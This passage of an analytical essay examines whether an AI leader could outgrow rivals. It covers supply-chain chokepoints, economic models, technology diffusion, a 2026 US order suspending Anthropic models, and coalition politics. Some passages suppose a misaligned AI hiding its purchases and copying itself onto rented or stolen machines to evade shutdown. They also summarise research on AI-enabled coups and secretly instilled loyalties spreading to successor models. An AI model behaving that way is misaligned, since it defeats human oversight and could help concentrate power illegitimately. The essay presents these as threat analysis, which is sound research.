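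By then China seemed to have squandered its leverage. Its share of mining eventually fell to 69 percent, and Akimitsu notes that manufacturers use nearly 30 percent less rare earth per unit than in 2010. But the fall in prices bankrupted the American mine's owner in 2015, and China still processes 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a share that has hardly changed.

In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year before. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan. In early July the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed in May, as part of a deal to resume rare-earth exports. China announced much broader controls in October,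 then suspended them for a year after the two presidents met.

China gained far more leverage from restricting rare-earth exports in 2025 than in 2010, although buyers had had fifteen years' warning. In 2010 many buyers could give up low-value uses, such as polish. In 2025 the export licences covered the strong magnets used in car motors. Ferrite, the usual substitute, has about a tenth of their magnetic strength. The licences also let officials decide which companies got supplies, and car makers held only weeks of stock.

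Given enough time, manufacturers can redesign even magnets to use less heavy rare earths. The US Department of Energy estimates that if the price of heavy rare earths doubled, makers of certain magnets would use about 43 percent less of them. This corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.8, high enough that a shortage would do little damage to output once manufacturers had redesigned the magnets, though a car maker with three weeks of magnets in stock would run out before then.

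China's dominance in rare earths doesn't come from geology. China has about half the world's known reserves, but Brazil has a quarter and produces almost nothing. Akimitsu argues that private firms don't build rival refineries because the dominant producer can lower its prices until its rivals fail. In July 2025 the US Defense Department took a stake in the company that now owns the American mine and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. This should keep the company from failing as the previous owner did, but new refineries still take years to build.

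### American chips and China's response

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the restrictions. The controls targeted Chinese AI developers but also hurt their suppliers. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in early 2025 when new rules blocked a chip it had designed for the Chinese market.

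Chinese companies first stockpiled chips. Samsung shipped them an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, worth about $1.4 billion, in December 2024 alone, before the new rules closed the market. They also bought from one another. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, earned more than $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 20 percent more than in the previous quarter. CXMT, which makes ordinary memory chips, raised its share of the world market from 4 to 10 percent in a year.

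Progress has been much slower at the steps that are hardest to replace. SMIC has 5.4 percent of contract chipmaking, less than a thirteenth of TSMC's share. CXMT isn't among the makers of high-bandwidth memory that Counterpoint Research lists. ASML has never sold an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that had yet to produce a working chip. That month, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if it could get permission, which suggests that Chinese chips were still a poor substitute.

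The controls have done less to stop China from making AI models. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models that Epoch AI counted in 2025, and American organisations released 68. In July 2026, Chinese models also handled about two thirds of the requests on the website that Akimitsu's figures come from. Neither number measures quality, and that website's users may be especially keen on cheap models. But a country can clearly develop competitive AI with fewer and worse chips than its rival.

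One reason is that chips last for years. A data centre that can't buy new chips can keep running on its old ones, whereas a gas furnace goes cold when its supply is cut off. An embargo on chips therefore limits growth more than current production. If two countries start with equal computing power, and one doubles its computing power every year while the other keeps only what it has, the second will have an eighth as much as the first after three years.

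China also retaliated by requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banning sales to the United States in December 2024. The price outside China rose sharply, and firms in six countries, including Australia, Canada and the United States, announced projects to recover gallium. These projects don't need new mines, because gallium is already in the aluminium ore that refineries process. One study estimates that existing ore and zinc streams could yield five times current gallium production.

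It is hard to say whether the United States or China has come out ahead. The United States slowed China's access to computing power, probably by several years at the most advanced steps. But it also pushed customers who would once have bought from abroad toward SMIC and CXMT, and in 2025 it found that China could threaten its car industry in return. At the end of that year it agreed to let Nvidia sell a better chip to China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

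### A veto or a weapon

These episodes support two opposite conclusions about a leader in AI. The first is that dependence weakens the leader, because it needs Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and Chinese minerals, and losing any one of them could stop it. If it needs eight suppliers, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of continuing to sell during a crisis, there is only a 43 percent chance that all eight will.

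The other conclusion is that chokepoints let a few actors coerce the rest. Akimitsu cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that states can turn economic networks into weapons if they have legal power over the central firms. On this view, a leading country doesn't have to fear eight vetoes if it can influence their holders. The Dutch government decides where ASML may sell its machines, but it blocked sales to China under American pressure, and the machines contain American parts.

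The veto argument is strongest when the leader is a company. TSMC could ruin any one AI developer by giving its production slots to a competitor, and the developer could do little in return. The argument is weaker when the leader is the United States, which has legal power over Nvidia and the main makers of chip-design software. It may not apply at all to a misaligned AI that buys through ordinary firms, because its suppliers wouldn't know they were selling to it.

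A veto also hurts the supplier that uses it, because the supplier loses income and its customers will look for a replacement even if it later changes its mind. Suppose a cut-off costs the customer 10 a month until it finds another source after a year, while the supplier loses 2 a month permanently. The customer loses 120 in total and the supplier only 24 in the first year, so the customer has good reason to fear the threat. But after five years the supplier has also lost 120, and it no longer has any power over the customer.

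Chokepoints are therefore most useful to a supplier that needs a concession quickly. China got one within three months in 2025. Russia tried to change German policy towards Ukraine over a much longer period and failed. A supplier could restrain an AI leader for decades only if the leader remained unable to replace it.

Davidson suggests that a leader could stop trading and still outgrow the others if everyone lost two thirds of their output, but the losses might not be equal. In the elasticity example, one side could lose 18 percent of its output while the other lost 1 percent, even if both lost half of an equally cheap input. The difference would come entirely from how easily each could find a substitute.

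### How AI would change the time to replace a supplier

Advanced AI could make suppliers much easier to replace by designing new machines, finding substitute materials and learning from far more experiments than human engineers could follow. It would still have to acquire the tacit knowledge used in chip factories, and wait for concrete to set and new equipment to arrive. Akimitsu notes that a mine takes four or five years to build even when people already know where the ore is.

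Suppose a country needs four years to design a rival to an essential machine, two years to build the factory and two more to make the factory work reliably. If AI makes design ten times faster and halves the time needed to make the factory reliable, the total falls from eight years to 3.4. Construction then takes up more than half of the total. To get below two years, the country would also need robots that could build faster than people, or a design that didn't need a new factory.

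But if AI also speeds up growth, a shorter delay might do more harm. An economy that doubles every twenty years grows by about a third in eight years, so it would lose roughly that much growth if a missing supplier halted it for that long. An economy that doubles every year, about the rate Binder estimated for one run by robots, would grow more than tenfold in 3.4 years, so a halt of that length would leave it far behind a rival that kept growing. Chokepoints will lose their power only if the time needed to replace a supplier shrinks faster than the economy's doubling time.

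For a while, the companies and countries that hold chokepoints could have more power over an AI leader than they do now. Their power would be greater if growth depended on new chips and machines than if the leader could keep improving its software on the chips it already had.

The leader would probably end its dependence on foreign suppliers before they ended theirs on it, because it would have the best AI for designing replacements and the most money to build them. If it could replace what it bought from them in two years, while they needed six to replace what it sold them, then for four years it could cut them off without fearing that they would do the same. ASML and TSMC would still be the only outside sources of what they make, but the leader would no longer need them. Suppliers who saw this coming would have a reason to make their demands while a refusal to sell could still stop the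 leader.

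## Whether an early lead lasts

A leader that no longer needed its suppliers would gain little from its independence if rivals soon caught up. Early leads in steam power, electricity and other general-purpose technologies faded as other countries copied the technologies and invested. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses a mathematical model of two competing economies to examine what would make a lead in AI grow instead. The paper covers AI that can do any work a person can.

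A decisive economic advantage depends on whether the gap is growing, not on how large it is. A country 5 percent richer than its rival might have such an advantage if its success keeps leading to more success, while a country ten times as rich doesn't if the rival is catching up. Having a decisive economic advantage doesn't mean that a country could give orders to its rival or defeat it in a war.

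### Two economies and four gaps

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. Each makes a single kind of good using capital, human workers and AI. The model tracks four gaps between them. The technology gap is how much better the leader's technology is, and the deployment gap is how much more the leader uses AI in production. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on, and the capital gap covers other machines and buildings.

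Sytsma measures each gap on a logarithmic scale, on which 0 means that the economies are equal and every 0.69 doubles the leader's advantage. When hardware is plentiful, the gap in income per person is

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

Suppose the two economies are equal until the leader's technology becomes twice as good. Its income per person rises at once to about 1.6 times the follower's. The new technology also makes it worth building more factories and machines, and once the leader has built them, its income per person is twice the follower's.

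Sytsma considers cases where this investment happens immediately and where it happens gradually. When it is gradual, the income gap grows later, but it still grows if the technology and deployment gaps keep growing.

### How a lead could reinforce itself

A lead can grow most directly through the use of AI to improve AI. If the leader's systems are better at research, they may improve faster than the follower's and so become even better at research.

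A lead can also grow through use, a process Sytsma calls a flywheel. An AI system used in a thousand hospitals encounters more unusual cases than one used in ten. Its developers learn from its mistakes and improve it, so more hospitals want to use it.

The third way is through investment. A richer economy can afford more chips and data centres, so it can use more AI, learn more from using it and become richer.

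Other forces close the gaps. The follower copies the leader's technology and builds its own data centres, while the leader runs out of new places to use AI. If hardware is plentiful and both gaps would otherwise shrink, the flywheel is strong enough to widen them when

βρ > λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>

Here β is how strongly a deployment gap widens the technology gap, and ρ is how strongly a technology gap widens the deployment gap. λ<sub>x</sub> is the yearly rate at which the technology gap grows or shrinks by itself, and λ<sub>z</sub> is the same rate for the deployment gap. Both rates are negative if the follower tends to catch up.

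In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9, and λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink by about 18 percent a year without the flywheel. The gaps grow because βρ is 0.81, while λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> is 0.04. In another example, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> are both −0.25. The follower catches up because βρ is 0.005, while λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> is 0.0625.

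The flywheel in the first example widens the lead very quickly. If the leader began with 1.2 times the follower's income, split equally between better technology and wider use, it would have 1.4 times after one year, 2.1 times after two, 4.4 times after three and 20 times after four.

It would probably run short of hardware before then, because its use of AI would grow faster than its stock of chips. When hardware is the limit and investment is fast, the gaps grow if

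βμ > λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ)

where μ is how strongly the income gap widens the hardware gap and λ<sub>h</sub> is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself. In the first example, μ is 0.1 and λ<sub>h</sub> is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The leader still pulls away, but the gaps, on the logarithmic scale, now take about four and a half years to double instead of one.

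A shortage of hardware can also stop a leader from pulling away. In Sytsma's example of a stable gap, the flywheel condition holds easily, since its left side is 0.08 and its right side is 0.0225. Once hardware is the limit, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the condition fails and the gaps stop growing. A shortage therefore favours the leader only if the leader can turn its extra income into hardware fast enough.

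### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random. The runs also differed in how long the leader's head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. At the extreme, a leader could finish a two-year head start with technology seven times as good as the follower's.

The table shows how often the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two incomes started equal, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to reach that ratio in 20 years.

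| Length of head start | Share of runs with fast investment | Share of runs with slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made an extreme gap more likely but had little effect on whether the follower eventually caught up. The two economies converged in 20 to 24 percent of runs for every length of head start and both speeds of investment.

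In about another 28 percent of runs, the gap was growing but hadn't reached 100-fold after 20 years. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages too, although the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. So about four fifths of all runs ended in a decisive economic advantage, but in more than a third of those the gap was still modest after two decades.

The 100-fold gap also compares income per person, not total output. If the follower had four times as many people as the leader, the leader's total output would be 25 times the follower's, still 96 percent of their combined output.

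AI progress was self-reinforcing in 1,942 (96 percent) of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, and those 1,942 took about ten years on average. Investment in hardware was the main cause in another 80 runs, which usually took longer, and the flywheel alone was the cause in the other two.

Sytsma also tested two strategies the follower could use once the leader's income was five times its own. The stronger one, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on chips with restrictions on supply chains and construction. Even in its strongest form, it prevented the 100-fold gap in only 12 percent of the cases with self-reinforcing AI, and delayed it by an average of 1.3 years in the rest. It prevented the gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing AI, though there were only about 80 such cases.

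Acting earlier helped the follower. With self-reinforcing AI, strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower began while the gap was still small. But this result depends on the assumption that the follower can impose these restrictions. A country with a fifth of the leader's income might not be able to, unless it or its allies controlled a chokepoint.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

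Sytsma chose a range for each uncertain quantity and gave every value in it the same chance. Different ranges would have produced a different share of runs with a 100-fold gap, so finding that gap in half the runs doesn't show that it has a 50 percent chance of happening.

The range for λ<sub>x</sub>, from −0.30 to 0.50, matters most. A positive value means that the technology gap is self-reinforcing, and 62.5 percent of the range is positive. Whenever λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, the flywheel condition holds, because λ<sub>z</sub> is always negative, which makes the right side of the condition negative. So in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, the choice of range guaranteed that the leader would pull away.

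About 78 percent of those 2,500 runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500. The overall share would have fallen from half to about one in twenty if Sytsma had allowed only negative values, and risen to more than three quarters if all the values had been positive. The simulations are therefore good evidence that self-reinforcing AI progress matters a great deal in this model, but they are not evidence of how likely such progress is.

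Sytsma is open about how much of the reasoning behind the upper limit is guesswork. AI software has recently improved about as fast as if computing power had doubled every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, adding three times the original rate. Sytsma also assumes that half of the extra progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of that half remains as a lead after rivals have copied what they can. Multiplying these figures gives an upper limit of 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5.

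The calculation assumes that a quarter survives copying. If only a tenth survived, the upper limit would be 0.21, and 41 percent of the range would be positive. The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research.

Another feature of the equations that favours extreme results is that the follower catches up at the same rate however far behind it is. In reality, a follower far behind has more to copy and more reason to copy it. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap might settle at a very large size instead of growing without limit.

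The model has only one kind of good, so it can't represent a leader that has excellent AI but needs a Dutch machine to make its chips. The two economies also don't trade goods. Technology spreads between them at a fixed rate, but the model doesn't include the ways this happens, such as sales of AI services, foreign investment and people changing jobs. In an appendix, Sytsma acknowledges that trade could either widen or narrow the gap. A follower that imported the leader's AI-made products might become richer but have less reason to develop its own.

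The model also leaves out loss of control. It assumes that AI can do all human work. A version in which AI only partly replaces people can still produce a decisive economic advantage, though probably at a different speed.

### Where the new technology would be built

The model reduces the spread of technology to a few numbers. That spread is also Davidson's biggest reason to doubt that one country could outgrow the rest. In his Forethought essay, he points out that Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that other countries had developed.

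AI developers have copied one another in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on training methods from American companies. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, included a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power for reasoning. Davidson says the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can also train other models on its answers. And it would be hard to stop a foreign rival from buying a robot and taking it apart.

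Davidson's main argument is that if American companies had the best AI, they would compete to sell it to foreign manufacturers. They would have a lot of thinking work to sell, and it would be worth most when combined with factories, workers and raw materials. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If German factories built robots under the direction of American AI, those robots would then build more robots in Germany.

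Suppose the United States invents the first robots, but they are spread in proportion to world output, with 25 in the United States and 75 elsewhere. If each group doubles three times, there will be 200 in the United States and 600 elsewhere, so the United States will still have only a quarter of the robots.

The American government could ban these sales, but the companies might then lose customers to Chinese AI, and many Americans would object to excluding other democracies. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could instead tell their AI not to help foreigners copy new technology, or use their profits to buy the foreign factories.

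### Whether copying could keep up

Kokotajlo agrees that AI companies would sell abroad, but he thinks rivals would copy too slowly for it to matter. People leak secrets, take products apart and redesign their factories at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, rivals without similar AI would still take months or years to copy each product, and by then it would be obsolete.

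If technology improves by 3 percent a year and rivals take two years to copy each improvement, the leader's technology is about 6 percent better than theirs. The table shows what would happen if progress became 100 times faster.

| How long rivals take to copy | The leader's technology compared with theirs |
|---|---|
| Two years, as before | 400 times as good |
| Ten weeks, ten times faster | 1.8 times as good |
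| One week, 100 times faster | 1.06 times as good |

Kokotajlo also expects fewer secrets to leak. An industry of thousands of people can't keep many secrets, because its employees talk, change jobs and sometimes spy. If AI did all the research inside a data centre, nobody would need to know the details, and there would be no human researchers to bribe or recruit. He thinks the leader could stop its AIs from leaking and would be better than its rivals at defending itself against hackers.

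Davidson agrees that there would be less spying, but he suspects that spies and hackers account for only a small part of diffusion. Rivals probably learned more about o1 from OpenAI's announcement and sales. He also sees no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with extra clues.

Davidson and Kokotajlo were partly imagining different situations. Davidson assumed that both sides would have similarly capable AI, while Kokotajlo was describing a leader with superintelligent AI and rivals without it. They came closer to agreeing when they considered the same case. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if every country had its own superintelligent AI. Davidson estimated that, if AI research accelerated as it does in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers who thought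 four times as fast. He agreed that Germany might then be unable to catch up using Chinese AI six months behind the American leader's.

Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about how long the advantage would last. Davidson thinks progress in AI software might slow years before the construction of factories and robots is finished, so rivals would get equally good AI in time to join in. Kokotajlo expects rapid software progress and construction to overlap, so the leader would already have most of the useful machinery by the time its rivals' software caught up.

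The number of leading companies matters too. If two American developers had equally good AI, German firms could probably rent it from one of them and use it to copy other American products. A single developer that made most of the new technology itself would have good reason not to rent out its AI.

### How far behind rivals are in late 2026

No AI developer has had a long lead recently. On Epoch AI's index of model ability, which combines many tests, Google took the lead in November 2025, lost it to OpenAI in December, regained it in February 2026 and lost it again in March. In May, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored within about four points of one another, with overlapping margins of error. By 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a different index.

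Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a useful test of diffusion because developers can't easily take them back once they are released. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model on public sale had first matched each open one. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

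Other measurements give somewhat different lags.

| Source | What it compares | How far behind open-weight models are |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a longer lag for hacking and other cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained some open models on the public questions or similar ones, so scores on public tests could overstate those models' abilities.

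It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, calculates that DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o was first released. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But by Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind, further than Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release. None of these sources suggests that open-weight models have fallen years behind.

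This is good evidence that a small lead in AI does not yet grow quickly by itself. It is weaker evidence that technology spreads easily, because rivals also do their own research. In Sytsma's equations, a follower that did no research would have to catch up at ten times the fastest simulated rate to stay four months behind. If its own research went nine tenths as fast as the leader's, the fastest simulated rate would be enough.

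### Who has the computing power

Computing power is much less evenly spread than the ability to make good models. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports, citing Epoch AI, that the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are less capable.

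The United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind. In terms of Sytsma's model, a large and growing hardware gap has not yet produced a large technology gap. One reason may be that Chinese developers learn from American models, as Davidson describes. In that case, they might fall further behind if American companies stopped selling their best models. The hardware gap could also matter more for using AI than for inventing it, because a country that can train an excellent model but can't run many copies will get less work out of it.

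Ownership of AI computing power is also becoming more concentrated among companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Five companies are still far from a monopoly, and some of them rent computing power to competing AI developers.

Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole, according to another Epoch AI analysis, but others still control much of the world's supply. The two companies' share could become much larger within a few years. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the world's total, which might slow them down. But a developer that had already secured most of the supply would leave little for anyone trying to catch up.

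### What public models don't show

These lags are all between models that developers have made public. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI's table of models, for example, lists a mathematics system from Google DeepMind as unreleased. If a company had used a model privately for three months before selling it, a rival that seemed three months behind would be six months behind. The rival might also have an unreleased model, though, so the measured lag could be too short or too long.

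Unreleased models matter most if companies use them to develop better ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how AI speeds up their research. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, did not think these figures were strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was about to begin. He was most struck by OpenAI's report that its researchers' spending on Codex, its coding agent, was doubling every month. The researchers probably get a lot of value from Codex, but some of the growth may come from people moving work they previously did with ChatGPT.

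Even if AI made research much faster, one company's lead would not necessarily grow. If several companies had equally good AI, their research would speed up together. A company three months behind would get the same speedup three months later, which would make little difference at today's pace. But if progress became 100 times faster, even lags as short as those of 2026 could matter much more. A company still 93 days behind would be missing the equivalent of 25 years of progress at today's pace.

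A developer could make copying harder by keeping its best model to itself, but it would give up sales that help pay for its computing power. This would make commercial sense only if the model was worth more in the company's own research or factories than customers would pay for it. A growing delay between finishing models and selling them could therefore be an early sign that a lead had begun to reinforce itself, though developers also delay releases to test whether a model is safe.

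## Whether governments and rival coalitions could stop a leader

Someone with enough power can end even a lead that keeps widening. For a company, the obvious candidate is its own government, which grants its licences, enforces its property rights and has an army. A leading state has no government above it, so only other states or its own people could hold it back.

### What a government can do to a company

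In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could act. At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it announced the same day that it was switching both models off for everyone.

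Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It understood that officials were worried about a method someone had used to bypass Fable's safeguards and find flaws in software. The company replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. It often sends such letters about chips going to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a foreigner who sends Fable a question gets an answer, not the model itself. The department had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, saying that using cloud software remotely is not an export.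 Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

None of this kept the models running. A customer sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls about a week later, and the models returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that an official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to. A company with offices, staff and data centres in a country will usually obey an order before challenging it, so in the short run a government can stop the company even with a weak legal case.

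The government has kept using this kind of pressure. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for such releases but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

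Governments' other powers are slower or more drastic. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes competition policy as a critical tool against concentration in AI, but a monopoly case can take years. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge ruled against Google in August 2024, and in September 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. The company in Davidson's scenario had nine months to outgrow the world. Blocking a merger is quicker and might stop a leader from buying its rivals, but it wouldn't stop a leader from building its own factories.

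A government can also take over a company, as the Dutch government did with Nexperia. In April 1952 President Truman seized most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The owners complied but sued, and they got their mills back eight weeks later, when the Supreme Court ruled that Truman lacked the authority. In a fast AI race, losing eight weeks might end a company's lead, even if a court later ruled the seizure unlawful.

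### Where that power runs out

The June order worked by cutting off customers. It would have done much less to the company Kokotajlo describes, which keeps its best AI for its own use. Officials would first have to find out what that company was doing inside its data centres. They would also have to act before so many hospitals, banks and ministries relied on its services that shutting those services down would cause a national emergency.

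Holding back a company also conflicts with a government's aim of having its country lead in AI. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* argues that the export restriction was hard to sustain while other developers offered similar abilities. Stratfor warned that such limits could help Chinese developers. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers cannot control open-weight models they have already published.

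The Commerce Department sent its letter to a company that obeyed it and could switch its models off. If a misaligned AI had instead copied itself onto rented or stolen machines, officials would not know whom to order to shut it down. They would first have to find the machines, whose owners might not know what was running on them.

The order also doesn't show that anyone could stop a leading state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if one project developed superintelligence well before anyone else and became, in effect, a world government. It argues that a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government has far more military power, can monitor it, and can take it over. A government's project has no such overseer. A government that seized a leading company to stop it from dominating would then have the AI that had made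 the company dangerous.

Carvalho describes a more gradual merger between governments and AI companies. Governments desperate for growth and afraid of their rivals give the companies special, favourable rules. The companies absorb more of the economy, including energy and logistics, until governments bring them into the security state. Together they could punish a foreign country by cutting off its AI, much as a general strike cuts off labour. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, but each step would probably look reasonable to a government racing its rivals.

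### How a state could fail from within

People inside a government can sometimes stop it from abusing its power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could weaken this protection. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a state has needed help from soldiers and officials, who could refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

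Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways AI could make such refusals matter less. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company might secretly train its models to be loyal to her, and those models might pass the loyalty on to the models they helped build. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents and design weapons.

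Needing fewer people would also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people need to know, the chance rises to 82 percent.

A coup today would still need many people, since AI does very little physical work and armies use human soldiers for almost everything. But coups have often succeeded with a small part of the army while the rest stood aside, so a modest number of obedient military robots might be enough, long before AI could run industry alone.

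Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, and independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties. They also want armies to use systems from several developers, so that nobody who corrupted one could control them all. These precautions are sensible, but they would have to be adopted by the presidents and chief executives they are meant to restrain.

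The June order is less reassuring because a government strong enough to stop any AI company could also decide which companies, and which of its opponents, had access to AI. One department made two leading AI models unavailable worldwide by sending a letter. In February the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

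### Why coalitions form and fall apart

Weaker states have often joined forces against a strong one because each expects to be next if the others fall, but these coalitions have often failed. France defeated five coalitions of European powers between 1792 and 1809. Prussia left the first by making its own peace in 1795, and Austria did the same in 1797. In 1814, members of the sixth coalition promised not to make peace separately and to keep 150,000 soldiers each in the field. Napoleon abdicated within weeks, though his enemies were already winning when they made the promise.

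One reason coalitions fail is that each member would prefer the others to bear the losses from acting. Suppose ten countries would each lose 30 if a leader came to dominate. Any six of them could stop it by refusing to trade with it, but each of the six would lose 10. A country's choice changes the result only if exactly five of the other nine join. It does better to stay out unless it thinks the chance of this is above one in three. If all ten stay out for this reason, the leader comes to dominate and each country loses 30.

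The leader can weaken the coalition further by offering countries separate deals. A country that thought its own refusal was decisive would want at least 20 to give in. A country that expected the coalition to fail anyway would settle for almost nothing, and each country that accepts gives the others more reason to expect failure. The leader could spend most of its money on the few countries that control chokepoints.

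Coalitions also need time to recognise a threat and agree on a response. If a leader starts with 20 units of output against everyone else's 80, and their output stays flat while the leader's doubles every year, it will match them in two years, or in twenty if it doubles every ten years. Coalitions may also notice the threat late, because the leader's share barely changes at first under Forethought's growth formula. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower that waited until the leader was five times richer rarely stopped it when AI progress was self-reinforcing.

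### Who would be excluded next?

A coalition could itself become the leader. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the world economy. A bloc with more than half of the economy can outgrow the rest, so 51 of them could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 behind. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, the winning group would shrink to 14, then 8, 5, 3 and 2, where it would stop because neither person would have a majority.

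This might make people reluctant to join. If the process stopped after one round, each of the 51 would go from 1 percent of the economy to about 2 percent. If it ran to the end and each was equally likely to survive, each member would have a 4 percent chance of getting half of everything and a 96 percent chance of getting almost nothing. The average share would still be about 2 percent, but most people would probably rather keep a safe 1 percent than gamble.

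Forethought's essay gives four reasons why this fear might not deter a coalition. Some groups will take the risk, just as people stage coups even though they may later be overthrown the same way. A bloc united by an ideology, such as democracy, might expect that no smaller group within it would find an equally strong reason to break away. Members might use AI to bind themselves not to split. And a single country needn't worry that 51 percent of its economy will abandon the other 49 percent, because its government can prevent that.

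Davidson finds ideology and government power the most convincing. Ideology seems the weaker of the two, since China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969 even though both were communist. A government could probably hold a country together, but everyone in it would then depend on whoever controlled the government. If AI made binding promises possible, all 100 people could promise at the start not to exclude anyone.

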